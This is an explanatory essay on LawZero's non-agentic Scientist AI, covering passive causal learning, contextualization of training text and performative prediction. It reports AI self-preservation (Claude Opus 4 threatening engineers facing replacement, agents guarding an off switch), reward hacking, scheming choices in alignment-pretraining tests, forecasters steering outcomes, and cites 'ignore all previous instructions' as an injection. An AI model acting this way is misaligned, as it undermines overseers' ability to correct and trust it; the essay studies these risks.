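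Acting doesn't remove the limit on learning counterfactuals, the top level of the hierarchy, either. As the hospital example showed, two models can give the same predictions for every trial and still give different answers about what would have happened to a particular patient. An agent that ran trials forever could not settle this any better than a system that only read its reports.

Two papers examine how large the gap between observational and interventional knowledge can be. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of models in which a rule of fixed length is enough to answer every observational question, while the length of the rule for interventions grows with the square of the number of variables. A network could predict observational data from these models perfectly and have learned almost nothing about what interventions would do. This is a worst case, and the gap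 may be smaller for ordinary data. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) studies models that give the same predictions for a whole history but different ones for interventions, and measures how far one has to move from the observed data to tell them apart.

### What a passive learner can use instead

Time order is probably the easiest assumption to justify, since causes generally come before their effects. If X always happens before Y, then Y doesn't cause X, but a hidden variable may still cause both, as severity did in the hospital example. A learner that gives equal weight to all three theories in the table assigns Y = 1 a probability of 0.63 under do(X = 1). Ruling out "Y causes X" raises that probability to 0.7, but time order can't determine which of the other two theories is correct.

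Observations can reveal more when part of the graph is already known. If the hospital had recorded severity, and someone had known that it was the only common cause of treatment and recovery, they could have calculated the treatment's effect from the recovery rates within each severity group. Researchers who infer graphs from data often also assume faithfulness, which means that independences in the data don't come from effects that happen to cancel. This assumption would exclude the drug with the two coins. If all effects are linear and the noise in each variable has a known, fixed variance, observations alone can reveal the whole graph.

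Any of these assumptions may be false, and a system can't always detect a false one from passive records. In a Bayesian learner, the assumptions are part of the prior, so its confidence about the direction of a causal arrow may come from its designers' assumptions rather than the data.

Records of experiments are a stronger resource. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that experimental data in a scientific paper are still experimental for someone who only reads the paper. The internet is full of trials, repair logs and accounts of debugging in which somebody changed something and wrote down what happened. A predictor can treat "a coin flip decided who got the treatment" as a fact to condition on. The chance of recovery if someone gives the treatment then becomes an ordinary conditional probability,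 the chance of recovery given that the patient had the treatment and that a coin decided it. The Scientist AI's Predictor returns only conditional probabilities, but for this reason that isn't a fatal flaw.

But the learner generally needs to know which records came from experiments. Suppose Y causes X, and in half the records an experimenter set X at random. X and Y agree 90 per cent of the time in the ordinary records and 50 per cent of the time in the experimental ones, which shows that X has no effect on Y. If nobody marked the experimental records, the learner sees 70 per cent agreement overall and can't tell from this weaker correlation which variable causes the other. Richer data may make up for missing labels. Lampinen and colleagues mention earlier work in which a deep-learning system inferred causal relations from data with unmarked interventions.

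A learner can also use people's written causal claims as evidence. Suppose writers are right three times in four when they say which of two things causes the other. One writer's claim that X causes Y then raises the learner's probability that X causes Y from 0.5 to 0.75, and its answer for do(X = 1) from 0.7 to 0.8. A second writer who reached the same conclusion independently would raise the probability that X causes Y to 0.9, but one who copied the first would add nothing. The learner therefore has to model where claims come from as well as count them.

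The system can, in principle, do more than index causes that people have already found, because old experiments can have consequences that nobody has drawn. If one laboratory has shown that X changes Z and another that Z changes Y, a system that combines the two results can predict the effect of X on Y, even if no one has tested it. If each link works 90 per cent of the time and there is no other route from X to Y, the answer is 0.82, as in the forward chain. Willig and colleagues, quoted by Lampinen and colleagues, therefore went too far in arguing that language models "simply recite the causal knowledge embedded in the data". But a passive learner can't settle the direction of an arrow if no experiment, claim or sound assumption bears on it.

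### Learning to experiment by imitation

Lampinen and colleagues tested how much a network can learn from passive training. Their main environment had five variables, A to E, joined by a causal graph that changed in every episode. An expert program first set each variable in turn and observed the effects. It then chose the intervention that would make a given target variable as large as possible. The network learned only by imitating recordings of the expert.

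The training data contained 1,277 different graph structures, and D did not influence E in any of them, even indirectly. The network was then tested on graphs where D was the strongest influence on E, and it had to choose its own actions. It still earned close to the best possible reward, and its choices matched the expert's more closely than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value or following correlations. So it had learned a way of finding and using causes that also worked for a link absent from its training data.

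The network needed varied training data to generalise well. It did less well with 428 structures, and with 195 it overfitted and did poorly. It coped better with a change in the form of the mechanisms, achieving more than 75 per cent of the best possible reward on nonlinear effects after training only on linear ones. In a version with ten variables, of which only five mattered in any episode, it learned to experiment on the relevant five, even when that combination had not appeared in training.

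Explanations helped when the data alone were ambiguous. In a second environment, the rewarded object differed from the others in colour, shape and texture at once, so the rewards didn't show which feature mattered. Networks that had also learned to predict sentences about shape chose by shape when the three features no longer occurred together, and those trained on sentences about texture chose by texture. A false explanation would presumably have influenced their choices just as much.

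Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. They showed it four worked examples of a similar game described in text. In these examples, only two of the three features earned the reward, while in the test the third feature earned it. Chinchilla could work this out by experimenting, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

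These results contradict the claim that passive training can teach nothing about intervention. They are weaker evidence that a system can learn causes without having goals, because the network copied an expert that was pursuing a target and learned to pursue targets. It also had to intervene at test time, and it did much worse when the researchers replaced its experiments with observation, as we would expect from Markov equivalence. Earlier work by Ke and colleagues, which Lampinen and colleagues cite, is closer to the Scientist AI. In that work, a network learned to infer causal graphs from observations and the results of interventions that it hadn't chosen.

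*The Causal Description Gap* refers to recent benchmarks on which language models' causal reasoning is uneven. Even a strong result would be hard to interpret here, because developers now commonly follow text prediction with reinforcement learning, and success after both kinds of training wouldn't show that passive text prediction was enough on its own.

### Probabilities over causal graphs

If several graphs are consistent with the records, a learner should treat all of them as possible. This is difficult because the number of possible graphs grows very quickly with the number of variables. Two variables allow three graphs without loops, three variables allow 25, and five allow 29,281.

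Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*, trained a network to draw graphs with roughly their posterior probabilities. Bengio was one of the authors. The method starts with an empty graph and at each step either adds an arrow or stops, and it never allows an arrow that would close a loop. Training adjusts the probabilities of these steps until the chance of stopping at a graph G is proportional to

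R(G) = P(G) × P(data | G)

This is the same weighting that Bayes' rule gives to whole theories, so each finished graph appears in proportion to its posterior probability.

Deleu and colleagues' method draws graphs in proportion to their reward, R(G). Given two graphs with rewards of 2 and 1, it draws the better one two thirds of the time, while an ordinary reinforcement learner would aim to draw it every time. The method still sounds like the training of an agent because Deleu and colleagues use the word "reward" and describe drawing a graph as a series of decisions. But the reward depends only on the prior and a fixed dataset, so events outside the computer can't raise or lower it.

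With five variables, the researchers checked the method against the exact answer by scoring all 29,281 possible graphs. Across 20 true graphs, with 100 data points each, the network's probabilities for individual arrows closely matched the exact ones. They then tested the method on measurements of 11 proteins in immune cells, for which biologists had already proposed a graph with 17 arrows. The score was the chance of ranking a real arrow above an absent one, so guessing gives 0.5. From 853 observations, the method scored 0.541, and the best of six rivals scored 0.548. In a separate test on 5,400 measurements, which included six kinds of intervention, the method scored 0.700, and an exact calculation scored 0.816.

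The two protein tests differed in sample size and in how the researchers prepared the data, so interventions may not account for all of the improvement. The biologists' graph may also be wrong in places. Still, nearly every method was close to guessing when it had only observations. The network sampled several different graphs from the same Markov equivalence class instead of settling on one, which is more encouraging for the Scientist AI. A learner has to do this to report 0.7 in the example above instead of a confident 0.9. But the method assumes that every variable has been recorded, and Deleu and colleagues left hidden variables to future work. They also found that it may have trouble as the dataset grows. A system meant to model the whole world would have to overcome both limits.

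### How many experiments, and who chooses them

Some questions will still need new experiments, though possibly not many. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) gives the number needed to find every causal arrow among N variables. The results assume no hidden common causes, no feedback loops, no selection bias, and enough data in each experiment to show exactly which variables are independent. If each experiment can randomise only one variable, the worst case takes N − 1 experiments. If each can randomise any number at once, log₂(N) + 1 are enough when N is a power of two.

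Testing many pairs of variables together reduces the number of experiments needed. An experiment that randomises only one member of a pair shows whether that variable directly causes the other. An experiment that randomises neither shows whether the two are directly linked, but not in which direction, and one that randomises both gives no information about the pair. Each pair therefore needs only one test of direction and one test for a link. One way to arrange this is to number the variables in binary, then randomise every variable whose first digit is 1 in the first experiment, every variable whose second digit is 1 in the second, and so on. Any two variables differ in at least one digit, so some experiment randomises one and not the other. A final round of observation, with nothing randomised, shows which pairs have a direct link.

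Learning the causal structure of 1,024 variables this way takes 11 rounds, including the round of observation, compared with 1,023 if each experiment randomises only one variable. If an experiment can randomise at most 16 variables, it takes 191 rounds. Real problems are harder, since hidden causes are common and no one can randomise a country's interest rate. But the schedule depends only on the number of variables, so someone could write it without caring what the experiments will find.

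When experiments are expensive, it makes sense to choose each one in light of the results so far. Bengio and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper that probabilistic predictions can be turned into experimental designs, so scientific discovery doesn't need agents trained by reinforcement learning. The calculation that gave 0.15 bits shows how this could work. It used only three probabilities (0.7, 0.9 and 0.5), which a predictor could supply. Ordinary code could repeat the calculation for every experiment on a list and rank them by information gain. Researchers could then cross out anything dangerous or too expensive and decide what to run.

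A system can calculate such a ranking without having the goal of acting to gain information. The knowledge-seeking agent is the limiting case of a system with that goal. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* places it "halfway between Solomonoff Induction and AIXI". Solomonoff induction is an idealised predictor that weighs every computable theory by its simplicity and its fit to the data. AIXI is an idealised agent that uses such predictions to get as much reward as possible. The knowledge-seeking agent acts, as AIXI does, but its goal is information rather than reward.

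An early version of the agent looked for observations that were hard to predict, which meant that noise distracted it, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains. In the example with X and Y, a fair coin has an uncertainty of 1 bit and the result of the trial only 0.88, so the agent would prefer to watch the coin. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview by MIRI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, Orseau said the agent might stare at a television showing static forever. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) fixed this by having the agent seek expected information gain instead, which is zero for the coin and 0.15 bits for the trial. The paper shows that the new agent learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take, which is causal knowledge that a passive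 learner may lack.

Orseau also thinks curiosity has an advantage over reward as a goal. An agent that maximizes reward may seize control of its reward signal, but a knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing by feeding itself observations, because it can already predict them.

Seeking only knowledge doesn't make an agent safe. Orseau and colleagues show that the knowledge-seeking agent avoids traps from which it can't escape. Being switched off would also end its learning, so if the agent understood its off switch, it would have a reason to protect itself, much as Bostrom argued for agents in general. It would also value an experiment on people by the information it yields and give no weight to the harm. The agent has a reason to protect itself because it adds up everything it will learn over its lifetime. A ranking of single experiments creates no such reason, because it scores only what each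 experiment would reveal.

The difference would shrink if a laboratory automatically ran the top-ranked experiment and fed the result back into the system. The system would still rank experiments the same way, but together with the laboratory it would now act to gain information. If the code also planned many experiments ahead, the combination would be close to a knowledge-seeking agent.

### The cost of resting in ambiguity

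LawZero would build its Scientist AI without curiosity. When the evidence can't separate two theories, the system "rests in that ambiguity", as Fornasiere and colleagues put it, and users would have no way to give it a drive to find out more. LawZero does want it to state causal hypotheses, and would train its generator to propose mechanisms in a form that people can inspect. But stating a theory in causal terms doesn't supply the missing evidence about which variable causes which.

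In the example, the system would keep answering 0.7 until someone else ran the experiment. We can use log loss to measure how much worse this answer is than the correct probability. If X causes Y, answering 0.7 instead of 0.9 adds 0.17 bits to the average loss, and if Y causes X, answering 0.7 instead of 0.5 adds 0.13. The average of the two is 0.15 bits, which equals the expected information gain from a single trial. The system incurs this extra loss every time the question comes up.

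This can lead to bad decisions. Suppose X is a drug, Y is recovery, and the drug is worth its price only if it raises the chance of recovery above 0.6. If the system answers 0.7, doctors will prescribe the drug, but every dose is wasted if X doesn't cause Y. The answer also doesn't show whether the theories behind it disagree, because it would be the same if two theories both gave 0.7. It would be better for doctors to also ask for the probability that X causes Y. If that were 0.5, they would know that a trial is worth running.

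Ambiguity mostly makes a guardrail more cautious. If two theories are equally likely, and an action is harmless under one but has a 20 per cent chance of causing harm under the other, the average chance of harm is 10 per cent. A guardrail with a 1 per cent threshold will block the action. This is sensible while nobody knows which theory is right, but if the action is in fact harmless, the guardrail will keep blocking it until somebody shows that it is.

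Passive learning is also slower. Lampinen and colleagues grant that active learning can be much more efficient in people, animals and artificial agents, and a company that lets its AI run experiments may pull ahead of one that doesn't. People can make up some of the difference by running the experiments that a passive system ranks highest and adding the results to its data. How much this helps probably depends on the field. A clinical trial takes years whoever designs it, so waiting for a human to approve the next one adds little delay. In software, an agent could run thousands of tests in the time a person takes to read one result, so waiting for people could take up most of the time.

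## Learning from human text without taking on its writers' goals

The trial reports, repair logs and causal claims that a passive system would learn from are mostly text, which people wrote for their own purposes, such as selling something, winning an argument or keeping a job. Fornasiere and colleagues see two problems with training a predictor directly on such text. The predictor learns how people use language to get what they want, along with facts about the world. And if it treats every assertion as true, it learns to repeat people's confident errors.

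These goals can be worrying. In the September 2026 post, Bengio points out that self-preservation and control over one's circumstances are pervasive themes in human writing. A model could reproduce both without being rewarded for it.

### Predicting a writer and imitating one

A language model's next-word probabilities are predictions about what a writer will write. A program turns these predictions into imitation by repeatedly drawing a word from them and adding it to the text.

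Suppose an employee learns by email that the firm will close their project on Friday, and that four in five people in this position write back to argue against it. A model that gives such a reply a probability of 0.8 forecasts accurately. Suppose a program then uses the model to generate and send a reply whenever someone emails it about closing a project. The system will argue against closure 80 per cent of the time. If there are only two kinds of reply and arguing helps, its MEG score for keeping the project open is 0.19, the same as the mouse's score for getting the cheese. Nobody specified this goal, and the model's forecasts are as accurate as they were before the program was added.

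Predicting and acting can also conflict. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li et al., 2024) compared language models with versions of the same models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people like. The versions trained this way were worse at predicting the next word of ordinary documents. Li and colleagues suggest that these versions settle on certain phrases that recur across their answers, which helps them write long, coherent replies but makes them poor at predicting documents without those phrases. The models are now old, but the result is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants a pure predictor, because the training to act reduced accuracy.

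*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) analyses a further problem with predictors that continue text. The most accurate continuation depends on who probably wrote the document, and the writer may be another AI system. Suppose AI systems write one in ten mathematical papers, but an AI-written paper is 20 times as likely as a human one to contain a brilliant proof. The probability that an AI wrote a paper that opens with such a proof is then (0.1 × 20)/(0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1), or 0.69. If a user asks the model to continue the paper, and that AI would have slipped something harmful into it, an accurate continuation may contain the harmful material too. The paper's main remedy is to choose prompts that make a human author more likely. Another remedy is to ask whether the proof is correct instead of asking for a continuation.

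### Does text about misbehaving AI make models misbehave?

According to Euronews (2026), Anthropic found in pre-release tests that its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes threatened engineers when told it could be replaced. The company now believes this behaviour originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil. This explanation was made after the fact, and developers train such models in several other ways after they have learned from text, so the explanation needs support from experiments.

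*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, provides some support. Reward hacking means getting a high score by cheating, for example by making a program's tests appear to pass. The researchers trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to do this but contained no demonstrations of it. The models then cheated either more often or less often, depending on the documents. The researchers describe the work as preliminary.

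In a larger experiment, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026, *Alignment Pretraining*) trained four language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied only the text about AI. One learned from ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed documents about AI, which made up about 9 per cent of the main training text. The other two learned from ordinary text plus millions of synthetic documents, such as news articles and science fiction passages, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. AI systems in high-stakes situations behaved badly in one model's synthetic documents and well in the other's.

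The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions that described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned, meaning it went against what the AI's developers or users would want. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the current AI's goals. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, and the researchers held back the rest to see whether any effect would extend to situations the documents didn't cover.

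| Text about AI in training | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI and adding good examples each made a clear difference. Adding bad examples had much less effect. It raised the score from 45 to 51 per cent, when random choice would score 50 per cent, and the increase didn't carry over to other situations. The margins of error that Tice and colleagues report cover only eight ways of presenting the questions, so they don't show how much the scores would vary between training runs.

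All four models then went through the same further training on conversations and on people's preferences between answers. Afterwards, when prompted to behave well, the model given good examples chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model given bad examples also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to remove later, though they found that some other ways of adding the documents did cause a lasting increase in misaligned behaviour.

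The results support the general claim that a model's choices depend on how AI systems behave in its training text, but it would be too simple to conclude that stories about evil AI make AI evil. Tice and colleagues say that their questions measure how a model predicts an "AI assistant" will behave. A developer who adds examples of AI behaving well gives the model a better character to imitate, whereas LawZero wants to remove the imitation itself.

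### Contextualization, step by step

LawZero would remove the imitation through contextualization, its method of separating claims from facts in the training data. Bengio calls this process "truthification" in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk about the research programme. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues illustrate it with the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 metres per second squared.

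1. Decide what kind of record this is. Direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proven statements are facts. Everything else is a communication act, which means only that somebody said or wrote something. The society's claim is a communication act.
2. Attach the source and date. The record now begins "The Flat Earth Society FAQ stated in 2025", followed by the claim. This record is true even if the claim is false.
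3. Create a latent variable for the truth of the claim. It uses the same words as the claim, but in the syntax reserved for facts and hypotheses about the world. Whenever the Explainer accounts for a record in which someone makes the claim, it must include this variable among the possible causes. It can add others, such as the society's loyalty to its doctrine.
4. Train the Predictor to estimate how likely the claim is to be true, given all the records.
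5. Put questions to the trained system in the factual syntax. It should then give a low probability that the Earth is accelerating upward, and a high one that the society would say so.

Sentences that can't be true or false go through the same process. "Hello!" becomes the record that Yoshua Bengio said "Hello!".

A network can learn about the truth of a claim even if no record settles it, because its estimate affects how well it predicts the records. Suppose a botanist would call a plant poisonous with probability 0.9 if it is and 0.3 if it isn't. If the Predictor gives the plant a 0.5 chance of being poisonous, it gives the botanist's claim a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6, for a log loss of 0.51. Raising the estimate to 0.9 would raise the claim's probability to 0.84 and lower the loss to 0.17, so training on the record raises the estimate. Minimizing the loss on this one record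 would raise the estimate to 1, but Bayes' rule gives a posterior of only 0.45/0.6 = 0.75. This is why LawZero wants a training objective that aims at the posterior.

Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with copies of the sentence "the Earth is flat". Each copy would make an ordinary language model more likely to repeat the sentence. They argue that for a system trained on contextualized data, the copies would only improve its understanding of the people who write such things.

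The labels can't guarantee this on their own, because the system still has to recognise copies. Suppose a flat-Earth website would post its claim with probability 0.99 if the Earth were flat and 0.98 if it weren't. One post then multiplies the odds of a flat Earth by about 1.01. But if the system treated a thousand copies of that post as independent reports, it would multiply the odds by more than 25,000. The source and date on each record should make this mistake less likely.

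Contextualization also leaves the system with the information it needs to imitate people. Bengio and colleagues argue that the Predictor could still produce a language model's next-word probabilities, because a user could ask how likely it is that a document with a given opening continues with a given word. They count this as an advantage because it means the new format loses no information. But a short program could use those answers to generate text, which would make the system an imitator again. Fornasiere and colleagues would let the public ask questions only in the factual syntax and would forbid questions about what agents would do, because someone could otherwise ask what an expert chemist would do in their position to make LSD.

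### Why facts might explain testimony

The botanist example leaves out another way that training could reduce the loss. It could raise the 0.3 to 0.9, which amounts to assuming that the botanist calls every plant poisonous. The record would then be easy to predict but would contain no information about the plant. Contextualization works only if the system explains most testimony by facts about the world instead of by habits of speech.

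Bengio and colleagues assume that, with enough data, the causal theories with the most posterior weight will usually give facts a central role. They call this assumption factual latent dominance. They offer reasons for it but no proof, and say that any real implementation should test it.

The state of the world generally causes people's beliefs, so a theory that includes that state should predict what people say better than one that starts from their statements. Facts also constrain one another, whereas the records of what two people said can both be accurate even if the people contradict each other.

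Another reason is that a theory with facts behind people's statements can describe those statements more briefly. Suppose a thousand texts say whether a certain compound dissolves in water, and 950 say that it does. A theory that treats each statement as a separate coin toss needs 1,000 bits to describe them all. A theory with one fact about the compound, and writers who are right 95 per cent of the time, needs about 287. The prior gives more weight to simpler descriptions.

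But a theory in which 95 per cent of writers repeat the same textbook needs about as few bits, whether or not the textbook is right, because a shared belief can serve as a common cause just as well as a fact can. Bengio and colleagues answer that the same variable must also fit paraphrases, translations, contradictions, measurements and whatever follows logically from the claim. An incorrect reading may fit some of this evidence but generally won't fit all of it. This seems right for the compound, because someone will eventually put it in water and record the result.

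*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) suggests where the assumption might fail, although its experiment used no source labels. Krestnikov trained small language models on 5,000 mathematical problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The score was the probability a model gave to the correct solution, divided by the total probability it gave to that solution and every error that could have appeared. A model that only matched the frequencies in the data would score 50 per cent.

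When the errors were random, a model of 86 million parameters mildly favoured the truth, scoring 59 per cent, and smaller models showed no preference. When all the errors on a type of problem followed one consistent false rule, the 86-million-parameter model showed no preference either. It scored 48.8 per cent, and 49.3 per cent when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length. With a different kind of false rule, the score for the truth was 55.6 per cent, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this exception. The idea behind the study was that models favour truth because it is easier to compress, but both experiments designed to establish this measured something else.

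Source labels might improve on these results by letting a system discount a false doctrine based on where it comes from. But without measurements, the system would probably have no way to determine which of two internally consistent doctrines to discount.

Even a system that includes the right facts could attach the wrong meaning to them. When an audience member at the talk asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio replied that the meaning of a latent variable might drift away from its words. Bengio had arguments against this but couldn't completely rule it out, and proposed testing the variables' meanings against those in an ordinary language model. The 2026 paper suggests checking whether answers stay the same when someone paraphrases or translates a question, and whether they change as they should between "X is true" and "someone said X".

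### Moral claims

Philosophers disagree about whether "torture is wrong" can be true or false. Bengio and colleagues reply that contextualization can avoid the dispute, because everyone agrees that a particular person either did or didn't say that torture is wrong. They claim accuracy only for statements with a definite truth value, and don't guarantee that the system would find the moral truth if there is one.

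This works for the records but less well for the latent variables. The Explainer must include a variable for the truth of each claim someone asserts, so the designers still have to decide whether "torture is wrong" is a claim. If they treat it as a preference, as the paper treats "Red is the best color", it gets no variable. If they treat it as a claim, the system will return a probability for it, which users may mistake for a finding. Either way, the designers take a position on whether moral statements are claims, which they didn't have to do for the records.

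A guardrail doesn't need moral truth as long as people define harm in other terms. LawZero says the Predictor could estimate whether an action violates a particular moral principle without caring about the principle. Someone can ask it how likely an action is to kill a person, and people can then decide what risk is acceptable. In the talk, Bengio called defining right and wrong a social choice that should ideally be made democratically.

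### Fields with almost no direct measurements

In much of history, politics and everyday life, nearly every record is a communication act. Bengio acknowledged in the talk that this leaves little training data in the factual syntax. LawZero's remedy is to require the explanation of each claim to include whether the claim is true, so that the system practises estimating facts even in fields where it never observes one. Bengio and colleagues also expect the system to learn the distinction between facts and claims in fields with measurements and apply it elsewhere, much as language models can understand sentences they have never seen.

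This may not be enough to fix the meaning of a factual question. Suppose a network has learned to read "X is true" as "most reliable sources say X". In chemistry, experiments sometimes overturn a consensus, so this reading would produce errors that training could correct. In a field with no measurements, this reading and the literal one might always fit the data equally well. The system would then report expert opinion as fact. Expert opinion is often the best answer available, but the system would still be predicting what people say, and contextualization was meant to make it estimate what is true.

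People's intentions are a hard case because, as Bengio and colleagues say of intentions, thoughts and beliefs, they are unobservable, and the best one can generally do is infer their probability. Yet a guardrail's decision may depend on whether the person asking for a chemical recipe means to use it. If the data leave the meaning of a factual variable largely undetermined, Bengio and colleagues want the system to report uncertainty or decline to answer. This is honest, but it would make the system less useful in the fields where people disagree most.

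### Errors in the sorting

Some program has to sort billions of sentences into facts and communication acts, and it will make mistakes. If it files a real measurement as something that somebody said, the system gives the measurement too little weight. Filing a false claim as a fact is much worse, because the system then conditions on a falsehood, and no amount of contrary testimony can bring the probability of that claim below 1. The error would also spread, because facts constrain one another. If the program made this mistake in one record per million, a billion records would contain a thousand false facts.

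Bengio and colleagues therefore make "communication act" the default category. They expect errors to be rare, but don't say how rare they would need to be. They recommend checking suspicious records and having the system abstain more often when safety is at stake.

The boundary between factual statements and communication acts is still unclear. LawZero gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement, and the 2026 paper gives "The Earth orbits the Sun". Scientists drew both conclusions from many observations, and in the talk Bengio counted claims in scientific papers as communication acts. A strict rule that accepted only direct measurements, program outputs and mathematical proofs as factual would leave even very secure science as testimony for the system to evaluate. A looser rule would require somebody to decide which science is secure, and any mistakes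 would be very hard for the system to undo.

An audience member suggested that an attacker who knew about the method could plant false data. Bengio answered that developers should label data as factual only if they know it is true, and that they must secure the process of collecting it. Contextualization should help against one common attack, in which a web page contains an instruction such as "ignore all previous instructions". An ordinary language model may follow the instruction, whereas the Predictor's data would record only that somebody wrote those words. But the safety argument in the 2026 paper assumes that nobody has chosen the dataset to cause harm.

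### What LawZero has built so far

LawZero doesn't appear to have published results from any model trained on contextualized text. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that the work was under way and that they were evaluating each component at increasing scales. The July paper contains no experiments. According to Be Giant, LawZero planned, as of November 2026, to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

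One obstacle is that Bengio and colleagues don't want to start from an existing language model, which has already learned from text without labels. But they say retraining such a model on contextualized data could provide evidence about the method.

A direct test seems affordable, since each of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 hours of computing on an H100, a common AI chip. Someone could contextualize their training text, including the added documents about misaligned AI, and train a model of the same size on it. If the method works, the model should learn from these documents that writers often portray AI systems as deceptive, but its estimates of the harm from a proposed action should roughly match those of a model that never saw the documents.

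## Predictions that change what they predict

LawZero wants its Predictor to estimate what is true rather than what people say. For some questions, though, the truth depends on the Predictor's answer. If a trusted system forecasts a run on a bank, depositors may rush to withdraw their money, and the run may happen only because of the forecast.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is about. A lender that judges an applicant risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Traffic forecasts change which roads people take, and crime forecasts change where police patrol, which may deter crime there. In causal terms, publishing such a forecast is an intervention that affects the outcome.

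### How accuracy can reward steering

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses a bank run as an example. In a simplified version, a run has probability 0.10 if the published forecast is below one half, and 0.98 otherwise. Two forecasts, 0.10 and 0.98, would be correct once published. A forecast that is still correct after people have reacted to it is called a fixed point.

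The forecaster is scored by squared error, (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. At a fixed point the expected squared error is p(1 − p), which is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 for the lower forecast and 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196 for the higher one. A system that chooses forecasts to minimise its expected error will therefore forecast the run, and so cause it. This makes it an agent, even though its only goal is accuracy and its forecast is true.

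In other cases, a false forecast gets the best score. Suppose an event has probability 0.1 + 0.6p when someone announces p. The only accurate forecast is the fixed point p = 0.25, because 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.25. Its expected squared error is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. If the forecaster announces 0 instead, the event has probability 0.1 and the expected error is only 0.10. For any p, the expected error is 0.1 + 0.4p − 0.2p², which rises from p = 0 to p = 1, so 0 is the best announcement. Log loss doesn't solve the problem. Its penalty for announcing 0 is infinite if the event happens, but the best announcement is still about 0.05, which makes the true probability about 0.13.

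Perdomo and colleagues call a forecast performatively stable if it is the best one for the outcomes it produces, and performatively optimal if it scores best when its influence on the outcomes is taken into account. Here 0.25 is stable and 0 is optimal. The optimal forecast can also be higher than the true probability. In one of their examples, a coin becomes more biased as the forecast moves away from 0.5. Suppose the coin lands heads with probability 0.70 after a forecast of 0.5, and adding 0.1 to the forecast raises that probability by 0.02. The stable forecast is then 0.75. The optimal forecast is 0.83, which makes the true probability 0.77.

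Checking forecasts against outcomes would expose the false announcement of 0 but not the steering in the bank example. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a predictor is close to stable if its forecasts, once published, match outcomes closely enough across a suitable family of tests. A forecast of 0.98 that causes a bank run would pass such tests.

### When training would produce a score-seeker

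Ordinary retraining fits each forecast to the outcomes that followed the previous one and doesn't look for the best score in this sense. If the first announcement in the 0.1 + 0.6p example is 0.50, the event happens 40 per cent of the time, so the next forecast is 0.40. The forecast after that is 0.34, and the series approaches 0.25. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable forecast if the loss has a suitable shape and outcomes aren't too sensitive to the forecast. In the bank example, retraining ends at 0.10 if the first forecast is below one half and at 0.98 if it is above, so the first forecast determines whether there is a run.

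The danger comes from anything that selects forecasts or forecasters by how well they score after publication. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists several ways this could happen unintentionally. A network may have learned to search for outputs with a high expected score. Companies may keep whichever models have the best records, which favours models that made their own forecasts come true. A network trained only on historical data may start to exploit its influence on outcomes once it has any.

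In Abram Demski's short story about a machine called the Predict-O-Matic, employees of the company that builds it argue over whether a system that only minimises prediction error will learn to manipulate people. One idea in the story is that a large predictor may contain many smaller ones competing for influence over its output, and the ones that help their own forecasts come true will tend to win.

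Some researchers want the optimal forecast. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, point out that stable solutions can have a much higher loss than necessary, and they develop methods for minimising the loss directly, taking into account how the predictions affect outcomes. This may suit a company with a narrow task and a loss that reflects what it wants. Using it on an oracle that answers questions about the whole world would mean training the oracle to make the world easier to predict.

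### Changing the score

The squared error and the log loss are both proper scoring rules, so a forecaster with no influence gets its best expected score by reporting what it believes. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that no strictly proper rule always rewards honesty when forecasts have influence. For every such rule, there is some case where the only fixed point scores worse than a false forecast. Such cases are common. If the true probabilities vary smoothly with the forecast and the relationship isn't finely tuned, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, except perhaps at the extremes. The bank example is an exception only because small changes in the forecast have no effect there.

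Suppose a forecast on a yes-or-no question is scored by squared error, and let α be the change in the true probability for each unit of change in the forecast. Unless the best-scoring forecast is 0 or 1, it differs from the true probability by α times the forecast's distance from one half. In the coin example, α is 0.2 and the distance is 0.33, so the error is about 0.07. An α of 0.2 can produce an error of up to 10 percentage points. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes and found an average distance of 0.10 between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities.

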